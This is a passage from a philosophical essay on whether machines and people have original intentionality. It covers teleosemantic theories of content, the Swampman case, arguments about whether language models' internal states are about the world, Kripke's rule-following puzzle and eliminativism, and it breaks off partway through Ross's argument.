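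A designed machine could therefore have original intentionality on its first day, which Dretske denied. This is awkward for Fodor, who had told Dennett that Searle was right about artefacts. None of his three conditions concerns biology, consciousness or how a system came to exist. He could say that the program fails one of them, perhaps because its response to horses isn't a law, or because it responds to a pattern of light on the camera. But light also has to reach the stable hand's retina before she sees a horse, and an electrode can set off her HORSE state as easily as an engineer can set a value in the network.

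Some machines have little claim to content under either theory. Dennett and Haugeland's automated encyclopedia has neither a camera nor a history of learning, and its entry on horses is connected to horses only through the people who wrote it. On Dretske's theory, some human states also lack content. If a newborn has an inborn state that responds to faces but hasn't yet learned anything about them, that state isn't about faces on his account, just as a network's states aren't about horses before it has processed its first photograph.

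## Theories that ground content in biological function and selection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories, also called teleosemantics, hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, such as the functions of the systems that use it. A newborn's inborn response to faces, for example, was useful to countless ancestors before the baby learned anything. Teleological theories let that history fix what the baby's state is about, which Dretske was reluctant to do. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau developed the best-known versions. Millikan starts from the same facts about natural selection that Dennett used to argue that human intentionality is derived, but she draws the opposite conclusion.

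### Proper functions

In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan (2014) defines the key term "proper function". A thing's proper functions are, roughly, the effects of its ancestors, or of the things it was copied from, that help explain why it exists. Pumping blood is a proper function of the heart, but making a noise isn't. "Proper" here means "own", as in "property".

Since a function in this sense depends on history, a thing can have a function that it can't perform. Metapsychology's review of Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning* reports that she compares a false representation, which is still a representation, to a can opener that is too dull to open cans. A thing can even fail at its function most of the time. A small animal's colouring has the function of hiding it from predators, although predators eat most small animals anyway. Dretske's learning theory had trouble because real learners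 seldom become perfect indicators of anything, whereas Millikan's theory requires only enough past successes to explain why the mechanism still exists.

A function doesn't make something a representation, though. The stomach has the function of digesting food and sometimes fails, but it isn't about food.

### From a function to a content

What Millikan adds is a signal between two mechanisms that selection has shaped to work together. One mechanism produces the signal, and the other, which philosophers call the consumer, acts on it. Take a honeybee that has found nectar and dances in the hive, after which other bees fly out to the same place. The reasoning from this arrangement to a content goes like this:

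(1) Dancing and following dances both spread because together they brought nectar to the hive.

Bees fly in different directions after different dances. If the dancer moves at an angle θ to the vertical, the other bees fly at an angle θ to the direction of the sun.

(3) In the past, flights at angle θ succeeded because there was nectar in that direction.

(4) So a dance at angle θ represents that there is nectar at angle θ to the sun.

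The dance's function is to get bees to nectar. Its content is the condition that explains how its consumers reached nectar when they relied on it. Because the mapping covers every angle, even a dance at an angle no bee has used before has a content. The stomach produces nothing like this range of alternative signals. In Millikan's theory, the content of a desire or other representation of a goal is instead the state of affairs that it has the function of guiding a consumer to bring about.

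The bees do not have to understand any of this. Millikan points out that the dancers return to the nectar by the roundabout route on which they first found it, while the bees that followed the dance fly straight there.

The theory also gives a new answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose cows at dusk set off the stable hand's HORSE state all through her training. Dretske would then have trouble saying that HORSE means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk", because he looks at what was present when the state occurred. Millikan considers why the actions that followed succeeded. HORSE leads the stable hand to fetch a saddle, and when that succeeded, it was because there was a horse to put it on. The cows contributed nothing to those successes, however often they caused the state, so on Millikan's theory HORSE means "horse".

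### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers usually test such theories with the example of a frog. When a fly passes, some state in the frog's nervous system links what it sees to a snap of its tongue. A small metal pellet flying past triggers the same response. Bergman lists the plausible contents of the state as a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. The state doesn't seem to mean "pellet", even though a pellet can reliably cause it.

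For Millikan, the frog's state means something like "food there". The state's consumer is whatever controls the tongue, together with the digestive system that the tongue supplies. Snapping kept past frogs alive when it put something nourishing in their stomachs, whatever its colour. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has therefore made a mistake.

Neander answers that the state means "something small, dark and moving". Biologists explain how frogs and toads catch prey by describing how the retina and brain detect certain sizes, contrasts and motions. On Neander's view, selection favoured a visual system that responds to those features, and the state's content should fit the biologists' explanation. The frog is therefore right about the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food, because its eyes and brain are working just as they did in ancestors that ate well. It would be wrong if,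 say, nerve damage caused the state to occur in front of a large, motionless lily pad.

Millikan and Neander can agree on the whole evolutionary history. Frogs ate because their visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things, and because those things were usually food. If either fact had been otherwise, the frogs would have starved. The two philosophers disagree about which part of this history fixes the content of the frog's visual state, and the history alone doesn't settle that. But if either theory is right, the state is about something that nobody assigned to it, and it can be wrong, which is enough to meet the definition of original intentionality.

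### Purposes that nobody had

Someone's thoughts must have meaning without an outside interpreter, as Searle's lecture on computation implied. Papineau argues the same in *Teleosemantics* and concludes that we need an account of how states can have such meaning.

Dennett denied that our thoughts have original intentionality, because natural selection built us to serve ends that weren't ours. Millikan accepts that many of our purposes come from selection, but she describes natural purposes, such as the stomach's, as "not mental, nor derived from anything mental". Intentionality arises only when something represents a purpose or a fact. Selection represents neither, so it has no content from which ours could be derived.

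Dennett and Millikan agree that selection represents nothing, but they disagree about more than the word "derived". Dennett takes the intentional stance towards selection, so he treats what a trait is for as partly a matter of interpretation. For Millikan, what a trait is for depends on which of its effects led to reproduction, and this is a fact about its history even if we lack the evidence to establish it.

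Searle's followers could object that natural purposes are purposes only as a figure of speech. Millikan replies that this assumes real purposes must be mental, which is the point in dispute. She adds that it doesn't explain why stomachs, which would also have figurative purposes, aren't even figuratively about anything. A simpler answer is that "proper function" names a certain kind of history, and whether a thing has that history doesn't depend on how we talk. A falling stone doesn't have it, because no earlier stones gave rise to this one by falling towards the centre of the earth. Searle feared that without his distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality we'd have to attribute minds to stones, but this test excludes them.

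If Millikan is right, Dennett's version of the parity argument fails at premise (2). People have feature R, since selection gave them purposes. But having such purposes is part of what original intentionality consists in, so it doesn't rule out original intentionality.

That doesn't rescue the asymmetry view. Millikan holds that an artefact made for a purpose has that purpose as one of its proper functions. The vending machine's function comes from its makers' intentions, so the content of its states is derived in the ordinary sense. But she also attributes proper functions to artefacts that people copy from earlier ones because of the effects those had, and she notes that people often copy behaviour without understanding what it is for. A potter may copy the lip of a jug without knowing that it prevents drips, but preventing drips is still the lip's function. So an artefact can have a function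 that nobody intended. Whether a machine's states have such functions depends on how they came about.

### Swampman

One objection to teleosemantics comes from a case Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends by name and goes home to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory none of its parts has a proper function and its thoughts aren't about anything. When Swampman says it would like some coffee, it has no desire for coffee, even though its neurons are exactly like Davidson's. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Dan Ryder reports that in an informal survey of naturalist colleagues, the Swampman case was the most important thing that kept them from accepting teleosemantics.

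One reply is that the theory describes what intentionality is in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. Millikan quotes Dennett, who says that if physicists found something that attracted iron but didn't have its molecules aligned like a normal magnet's, they would have more important questions than what to call it. Millikan thinks design is as essential to intentional systems as this alignment is to magnets. She adds that if we knew a creature's apparently rational behaviour was an accident, we'd be foolish to expect it to continue.

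Her last point holds for someone who has seen only the behaviour, but a neurologist who had scanned Swampman's brain could expect plenty more. The comparison with magnets still has some force, because many ordinary kinds depend on history. A mark the wind makes in the sand isn't a footprint, even if it looks exactly like one. Swampman is harder to dismiss because we use beliefs to explain what people do. If Davidson reaches for a cup because he believes it contains coffee, and Swampman makes the same movement without believing anything, the belief seems unnecessary. A teleosemanticist can answer that the brain's present state explains the movement in both cases, while content explains why there is a mechanism that makes such movements and why they usually lead to coffee.

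Another reply reduces the price. Landau and Keren describe the view of Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but holds that it will acquire some as it deals with its surroundings and learns from feedback. This is possible because Shea recognises more sources of function than Millikan's opponents usually have in mind. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the three processes that Shea (2018) counts as stabilising a disposition:

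- Natural selection. Frogs that caught food had more offspring, and the offspring inherited the tendency to snap.
- Contribution to a system's own persistence. Earthworms make the soil around them a better place for earthworms, and so help to keep themselves going.
- Learning from feedback. An animal repeats what has brought it something good.

If Swampman finds breakfast today, that is part of the reason it survives until tomorrow and still tends to look for breakfast. Within days, then, some of its states will have functions. But the theory implies that for the first few minutes, Swampman can shout "Fire!" in front of a burning tree without representing a fire, and defenders of the theory have to accept this.

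Swampman also makes it harder to deny content to machines because of their origins. If Swampman has thoughts from the start, then a thing's present condition is enough for it to have thoughts, and it can't matter that engineers built the robot. If Swampman has none because it lacks a history, you have to ask whether the robot has the right kind of history. Phenomenal theorists can avoid the choice by saying that Swampman is conscious and the robot isn't, but they still have to explain why the robot isn't.

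### Whose functions training produces

A neural network's states may acquire functions of their own even though engineers choose the goal on which they train it. Sheepdogs are a similar case. Shepherds, for their own purposes, spent generations breeding from the dogs that herded best. A modern sheepdog's skill at spotting a straying ewe exists because of those purposes, yet few people would conclude that the dog sees the ewe only in a derived sense.

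The shepherds chose a standard of success, but they didn't choose what any state of the dog's brain would be for, and most of them never thought about it. Similarly, the engineers decide how to score the network's output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers. Nobody decides what a given pattern of activity in the middle of the network will stand for, whereas somebody did decide what the vending machine's state Q was for.

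Breeding sheepdogs differs from training networks in two ways. A sheepdog's ancestors could already see before shepherds began breeding them, and breeding works on a population, while training usually changes a single network. The second difference matters little if Shea is right that learning in an individual can also produce functions. It is harder to say what a network's states have the function of doing, especially when the network has only ever processed text.

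### What fine-tuning selects against

Williams approaches this question through structural correspondences. Inner states correspond structurally to things in the world when relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things. For example, researchers gave colour words to three language models and compared the patterns of activity they produced. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns, so the models' states mirrored, to a modest degree, how people perceive colours.

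Such a match proves little, because matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The system's later processing must be sensitive to the relations among its inner states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside.

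A study of how models name capital cities provides some evidence of sensitivity. Researchers found that adding a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activity in certain layers changed the answer "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing other countries moved the answer from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

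Whether the model succeeds depends on what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, that hardly anyone hears about it for a while, and that nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is as good as ever if the task is to predict the word that people are most likely to write next.

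Williams uses Shea's account to decide between these descriptions. On that account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped stabilise the behaviour in the past, so the choice depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

In pretraining, the model receives a piece of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. Probable continuations are often true, but the procedure makes this adjustment whether or not the text is true. Williams therefore concludes that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations.

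Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the language model further. If the raters prefer honest and helpful answers, they mark down a false answer because it is false. Its falsity is then one of the reasons the model became less likely to give similar answers. Williams concludes that this kind of fine-tuning can give a model the task of getting the facts right. In the Kraków example, such a model would fail if it answered "Warsaw", while a model that had only been pretrained would succeed.

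This doesn't settle which models represent Poland. A model that only predicts text might still work out the true capital as a step towards predicting what someone who is bad at geography would write, and a fine-tuned model might rely on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes an experiment on cases where the facts and the word statistics differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers would adjust the model's inner states to better fit the facts, then to better fit the word statistics, and see which change improved its performance more.

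Researchers did part of this experiment in a 2023 study. Pushing two models' inner states away from a city's true coordinates made the models worse at identifying the city's country. But the researchers didn't try the rival adjustment. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had only been pretrained to predict text, and Williams thinks probability would have been the right measure for them.

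The weak point in the case for fine-tuning is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". One could therefore say that training selects for answers that seem true to raters, which is the disjunction problem again. The frog's case is less open to this objection, because a pellet won't nourish the frog whatever anyone believes about it. Still, children are in a similar position to the model when they learn about distant things. A child whose parents think that whales are fish gets praise for saying so, yet we conclude that she has a false belief about whales, not that her thought is about what pleases her parents.

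### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, draw a bolder conclusion from similar materials. Their title adapts an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether someone could learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry would lead only to more symbols. Language models work with vectors instead of symbols, but they too seem to have access only to more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of their states are nevertheless about the world:

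(1) A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information for the system to use.

(2) Some states of language models carry information about the world.

(3) Training gives some of those states the function of carrying it.

(4) So some states of language models are about the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them.

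In support of (2), they point out that people wrote the training text and that what people write depends on what the world is like. This gives the models only an indirect link to the world, but many of our own links are indirect too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about the paper's publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the models' dependence on such links for everything makes a substantial difference.

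Their main argument for (3) is based on fine-tuning. They imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by how much truth they contain. Training on these rankings preserves and strengthens inner states that help the model give true answers, and does so because of the information those states carry. The model may still make things up, but this doesn't count against its states having a function, just as missing a fly doesn't count against the frog's states having one.

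Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found patterns in its activity that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activity, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the patterns had acquired the function of tracking the board. They expect this mostly in limited domains, since ordinary conversation lacks the strict rules of a game.

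Williams, by contrast, says that pretraining gives a model only the task of predicting text. This claim is about the whole model, and Williams allows that a part of the model might help predict text by tracking the world. Similarly, natural selection favors frogs only for leaving descendants, and the internal state that makes a frog snap helps them do so by tracking food.

This bears on one of the candidates for R, the idea that a language model's states can't be about the world because a simple training goal shaped them. If a simple goal ruled out other contents, the frog's state and your belief that it's raining could only be about having descendants. So if teleosemantics is true, premise (2) is false for this candidate. Showing that a particular model has states about the world still takes evidence like that from Othello-GPT, but the simplicity of the model's goal is no reason to think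 it lacks them.

Teleosemantics also has to deal with a machine version of the Swampman case. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers to every question, and no inspection of their files could tell them apart, but they accept that the untrained model's states are about nothing. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because people made it from the original and so it shares the original's history. Teleosemantics also uses history to distinguish Davidson from his double, though this may seem an odd way to find out whether a machine's states have content.

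The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who uses Millikan's work to argue about the meaning of a model's words rather than its inner states, finds the appeal to fine-tuning odd for another reason. It makes intentionality depend on a relatively marginal procedure that isn't what makes the models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since very simple animals have states with content and a complex system might produce remarkable results without any.

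In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) argues against comparing language models with animals. A frog goes hungry when its detector misfires, whereas a language model that gives a poor answer gets a lower score from someone who has read it. Cojocariu argues that the model's history selects for good language, and that its connection with the world is only borrowed from the human raters. On this view, a child who learns the word "cat" already has a connection with cats from stroking and chasing them, and the word attaches to that connection.

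This fairly describes how much the models depend on people, but a state can get its content with other people's help without being about things only because they interpret it. Your thoughts about uranium depend heavily on the work of physicists, but they would still be about uranium if all the physicists died tonight. Unlike the model, you also have many thoughts that you didn't get from anyone's testimony. Cojocariu's objection is therefore strongest against systems that learn only from text and ratings. It has less force against the robot-control models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in their post, which learn from images, movements and the success of actions. Whether a gripper closes on the cup or on empty air doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that such learning histories might give machines contents that match no human concept.

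### Whether the theory assumes what it explains

The theories in this section all need a consumer that uses the representation, such as the mechanism that controls the frog's tongue or the bees that follow a dance. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that they therefore take for granted what most needs explaining. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that a state has content only if it already belongs to an organised system that uses it to guide behaviour. To explain where that organisation came from, we would have to cite earlier mechanisms with their own users, and so on. Wu raises the same objection to several other theories of mind, and limits it to how representation first arose, not how existing representations get their contents.

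The complaint doesn't seem to succeed against simple cases. Imagine a distant ancestor of the frog with a light-sensitive cell and a muscle. A mutation connects them, so that the muscle twitches when a shadow passes. The twitch happens to move the animal away from predators, and its offspring inherit the connection. Many generations later, the connection exists because shadows often came from predators, and by Millikan's standard the cell's activity now has content. Nothing had to treat anything as a representation beforehand.

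Wu would answer that a twitch is too simple. The states at issue are those that a system uses according to what they are about, and whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation. Such states typically also support inference and combine to form new ones. Millikan recognises a similar difference between tortoises, which rely on a few tricks, and animals that respond to the same stimulus differently depending on the wider situation. Saying that selection favoured the change only begins to explain how evolution got from one to the other.

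But the explanation has the same gap for people. We can't say exactly how our ancestors acquired such states, yet nobody infers that they never did. Wu suggests that language models may not have acquired them, and cites studies in which models did worse when familiar wording and associations stopped pointing to the right answer. Wu doesn't present these studies as proof, and because they date from 2023 and 2024, they are a poor guide to current models. People also reason less well when a valid argument leads to a conclusion they find hard to believe. If such lapses showed that a system had no contents of its own, they would show the same about us.

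## Whether any physical system means one definite thing

Millikan and Neander can agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what its visual state represents. One of them may be right, or it may be that nothing about a frog, or any other physical thing, makes its states represent exactly one thing. Haugeland's example of strings of arithmetical characters raised this doubt about machines. In this version of the parity argument, R is the lack of a single definite content. Those who deny that machines have original intentionality say that machine states could equally well mean several things, and the parity arguer replies that ours could too.

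### Plus and quus

The best-known case for that reply is in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that you have always used "plus" for a different function, called quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it with the symbol ⊕:

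- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum you did before today fits both columns. If you meant quus, 5 is the answer that keeps to your old usage, and 125 is a mistake.

The sceptic grants you perfect recall and complete knowledge of your own behaviour and mind, and asks which fact about you made it true that you meant plus. If someone who knew everything relevant couldn't find such a fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. And if there was no fact about what you meant yesterday, there is none about what you mean now. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", but he thinks it is hard to avoid.

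Citing the rule you learned (write the numbers in columns, add the units, carry if necessary) doesn't answer the sceptic, who can also reinterpret the words or images that make up the rule. Perhaps "carry" meant "carry, unless one of the numbers is 57 or more". A further rule for interpreting the first would have the same problem. A special feeling that accompanies the word "plus" doesn't help either, since no feeling contains the answer to 68 + 57.

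The puzzle is about words, but the philosopher Paul Boghossian points out that such arguments rely only on features of content, not on facts about what has it. They apply to sentences, thoughts and machine states alike.

### What you would have said

A more promising answer appeals to dispositions. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 yesterday, you would have said 125, which seems to rule out quus.

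The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus up to a number so long that you would die before you finished reading it. You have no disposition to give the sum of numbers that long, so your dispositions fit the new quus as well as they fit plus. Boghossian writes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that meaning plus has "an infinitary character", because there are infinitely many truths about how you ought to use the word.

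Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also cover infinitely many possible situations. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answers that we can imagine the glass there without changing what it is, but to imagine you adding two inaccessibly large numbers, we might have to give you a brain the size of the universe. With that brain you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that you can beat him now.

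Mistakes are a second problem for the view that a person's dispositions fix what he means. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and gets it wrong, but on this view he means some other function and gets it right. This is the disjunction problem applied to arithmetic.

Jared Warren proposes counting only what people do in the great majority of normal situations, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clear-headed person might mean some quus-like function and wrongly answer with the sum every time, and that the only way to exclude this is to build "she means addition" into the definition of "normal". This seems to assume what it needs to show. On Warren's proposal, meaning addition just is having such a stable disposition, so he can deny that anyone could have the disposition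 and mean something else. But he still has to account for the inaccessible numbers, and for Smith, who may be clear-headed.

Kripke's own complaint is more general. A disposition is a fact about what you will say, whereas meaning plus settles what you should say.

### A calculator that fell from the sky

A machine's mechanism can rule out the original quus, which would require a part that checks whether a number has reached 57. An ordinary adding machine has no such part, and something similar may be true of brains. But the mechanism doesn't settle the question for very large numbers, where real machines do change their behaviour. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. Its circuits explain the error, but they don't settle whether it is an adder that has reached its limit or a device that has correctly computed a function whose value from there on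 is "error".

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs, from a transcript, a 1984 lecture in which Kripke discussed machines. Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a pain because of its role in a system, and many compare mental states to the states of a computer running a program. Kripke asks what makes a physical device run a program for multiplication. No device with a fixed amount of storage always gives the product, so that can't be the requirement. An ideal machine with unlimited storage would, but it is an abstraction, and every physical version makes errors and eventually breaks down. So the device's outputs also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product of numbers below some enormous N and 0 otherwise.

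According to Burgess, the most important point in the lecture is Kripke's answer to the natural objection that the device would give the product if it didn't malfunction. A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics doesn't describe what things are supposed to do. The same device can malfunction as a multiplier and work perfectly as a nultiplier. Those may both be physical facts, but no further physical fact seems to determine which program we should judge it by.

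We rarely notice this because people design calculators and intend them to multiply. If an identical object fell from the sky, no designer's intention would make one of its outputs an error. Burgess thinks the brain is like that object, "a piece of meat" that we can regard as running many different programs.

A machine's states have a definite meaning only if its designer's intentions do. If an engineer's intention to build a multiplier doesn't settle whether the device should multiply or nultiply, the calculator's states don't settle it either. Someone who says that machines get their definite content from us therefore has to find something that makes a person's content definite. The person's own intentions can't do this, because the sceptic is asking what makes an intention to add different from an intention to quadd. Another designer's intentions can't do it either, unless one believes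 that a god has revealed what brains are for.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual account of physical computation against Kripke's criticisms, arguing that the account escapes them without becoming circular. If so, it would apply to both calculators and brains, and indefiniteness would no longer be a reason to deny content to machines.

Three claims now conflict:

- Some human thoughts have one definite content.
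- Human thinking is wholly physical.
- Nothing wholly physical has one definite content.

Dennett, Alexander Rosenberg and James Ross all accept something like the claim about physical things, and they draw three incompatible conclusions from it.

### Glug

For Dennett, a thought can have real content that isn't fully definite. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. All of it so far has been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call that glug too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means gaseous hydrocarbon, a category that includes both gases. They know no chemistry, so nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either reading. Saying that the word refers to whatever natural kind their samples belong to doesn't settle the question, because methane and gaseous hydrocarbon are both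 natural kinds, groupings that don't depend on human interests. Once somebody teaches them chemistry, they will come to mean one or the other, but Dennett says that until then there is no fact about which one they mean.

The tribe still has beliefs about the marsh. On both readings, they correctly believe that there is an explosive gas out there.

Dennett takes the general idea from W. V. Quine, whose example in *Word and Object* is a linguist learning an unknown language from scratch. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, since you never see one without the other. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that wouldn't settle the question, because the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs with". Quine concluded that two complete translation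 manuals could disagree even though both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one correct and the other wrong.

The implications for content in general aren't obvious. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, traces to Quine the view that nothing, including public language, is about anything. Veit calls this global content eliminativism and distinguishes it from Paul and Patricia Churchland's position, which denies that people have beliefs but needn't deny that a community's sentences have content. Dennett's more moderate conclusion seems to fit the examples better. Even if "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are equally good translations, both are better than "teapot".

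### Brains without content

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, grants that treating people as believers is useful but doesn't think this is a reason to suppose that beliefs exist. He argues that neuroscience has discovered how brains do what we credit to beliefs, and that content plays no part in it.

The research he describes began with HM, a patient who could no longer form many kinds of new explicit belief after an operation destroyed his hippocampus. Later work used mainly rats, because the experiments are invasive. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser recorded from neurons while the rats moved around, and matched the firing to the animals' locations. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular spot. In the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, grid cells and other specialised neurons fire in ways that depend on the size and shape of the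 enclosure and on the rat's direction and speed. The place cells combine these signals. An experimenter can tell from the recordings alone where the rat is and which way it is going.

Other studies examined how the same firing sequences are stored in memory. According to Rosenberg, the brain stores them in the cortex in the same order, or sometimes in reverse, but compressed about a hundredfold. They later return to the hippocampus, stretch out again, and combine with activity in the nucleus accumbens, whose cells store the effects of past reward and punishment. Researchers can use these patterns to predict which of two paths the rat will choose, without knowing anything about its earlier experience.

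All of this depends on which neurons fire, in what order and how strongly. Rosenberg, in *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that only the experimenters decode the firing patterns, while the rats are "just driven by them". Since human brains have the same kinds of cell in much the same arrangement, he draws the parity argument's most drastic conclusion, that thoughts with meaning have no more of a role in our heads than in Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

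The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. A state with original intentionality shouldn't need a reader, so it doesn't matter that the rat doesn't read its own place cells. And everyone who thinks that brains represent things already accepts that neurons affect one another only through their physical properties. If someone turned a maze around without the rat noticing, the cells for the north end might fire while the rat was at the south end, and the rat might run away from its food. It would be hard to explain what went wrong without saying that the cells misrepresented the rat's position.

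Rosenberg replies that "representation" implies less in neuroscience. He accepts Shea's account of the term as neuroscientists use it, which deliberately sets aside consciousness, the person's justification for a belief, giving reasons to other people, and sentence-like structure. Their absence is a fair reason to deny that place cells are beliefs, but not to deny that they represent anything, because a map on paper lacks all four features too.

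Rosenberg has a deeper reason for thinking that functions can't supply content. In *Disenchanted Naturalism* (2015), he argues that natural selection produces only the appearance of purpose, so nothing in biology is really for anything. Yet in his 2022 paper he uses the history of selection and learning to explain why brains and languages seem to have content. If that history can explain the illusion, it can also establish proper functions in Millikan's sense, whether or not we call them purposes.

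Introspection also seems to be evidence against Rosenberg. Horgan and Tienson ask you to imagine hearing the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". At first they are just noise. Then someone explains that "to dog" can mean "to follow", and you hear a sentence saying that dogs followed by dogs follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the difference shows that conscious thought has content. Rosenberg says you have only gained new mental images. But two people could have quite different images, or none, and both now see that the sentence would be false if the dogs that dogs follow never followed any dogs themselves. They seem to have come to understand the same thing. Rosenberg could try to describe this shared understanding, too, in terms of behaviour.

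Schweizer reaches a similar conclusion in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem* without appealing to rats. He agrees with Searle that manipulating symbols can't determine what they mean, because any formal system has many interpretations. Searle infers that minds aren't programs, but Schweizer keeps the idea that minds compute and infers that people don't have original intentionality either, although consciousness makes it seem to us that we do.

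### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

If nothing has content, neither does the sentence "nothing has content". Critics have long thought that this disposes of the view.

The quick version of the objection, that nobody can believe there are no beliefs, begs the question, because eliminativists think that something other than belief goes on when they put forward their theory. Paul Churchland compared this objection to telling people who deny that living things contain a vital spirit that they would be dead if they were right.

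Boghossian's version is more careful. He says that for a sentence or thought to have content is for it to have a truth condition, a way things must be for it to be true. Since the arguments against mental content apply equally to the content of words, the eliminativist must hold that no sentence has a truth condition. But "no sentence has a truth condition" looks like a claim that things are a certain way, so it seems to have a truth condition itself.

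Rosenberg first considers deflationary theories of truth, on which "it's true that snow is white" means no more than "snow is white" and "true" doesn't name a property. Boghossian had already argued that anyone who says certain meaningful-looking sentences lack truth conditions needs a richer notion of truth, because on the deflationary one any well-behaved declarative sentence has truth conditions. Rosenberg responds that philosophers have never agreed on a richer notion, and that a century of attempts to produce one have failed because of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). So he doesn't think anyone should base a proof of incoherence on such a notion.

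He also wants to say that neuroscience is better than the everyday theory of beliefs and desires, but he can't say that it is better because it's true. He therefore proposes that some real property, still unknown, explains why some theories predict well and keep improving while others don't. He calls theories with this property "eurt" and the others "eslaf", which are "true" and "false" spelled backwards. Eliminativists can look for this property as scientists look for any hidden cause.

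The word "predict" is a problem because to predict is to say in advance what will happen, and a prediction succeeds if that happens. Rosenberg would have to describe predictive success without using that idea, perhaps as a pattern in which certain marks on paper lead people to act in ways that benefit them. Edward Feser finds the same problem in an earlier essay in which Rosenberg says that brains store information and misinformation. A tree's rings carry information about its age only in the sense that a year's growth causes a ring, just as it thickens the trunk. Feser argues that in this sense the processes in Rosenberg's brain are no more a correct guide to reality than those in his pancreas. If "information" means more than this, Rosenberg's claim reintroduces content.

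Feser overstates the point about the pancreas, since a rat's place cells track its position and its pancreas doesn't. But tracking something isn't enough to be correct about it, and a theory about all brains has to do more than track its author's surroundings. Rosenberg hasn't contradicted himself, but for now he can't state the evidence for his view in terms that the view allows. He offers a research programme instead, and points to Brian Skyrms's models, in which creatures as simple as microbes can develop signals that coordinate their behaviour. Those models explain how signals can work without anyone thinking, but not how one theory could be better supported than another if neither means anything.

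### Ross and Feser

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, keeps definite content and gives up the claim that thinking is wholly physical. Ross's argument runs as follows:

(1) Some thinking is determinate. When you add, you are adding and not quadding, and when you reason validly, your reasoning has a definite valid form.

(2) No physical process is determinate in that way, and neither is any function among physical states.

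(3) So some thinking is not wholly physical.

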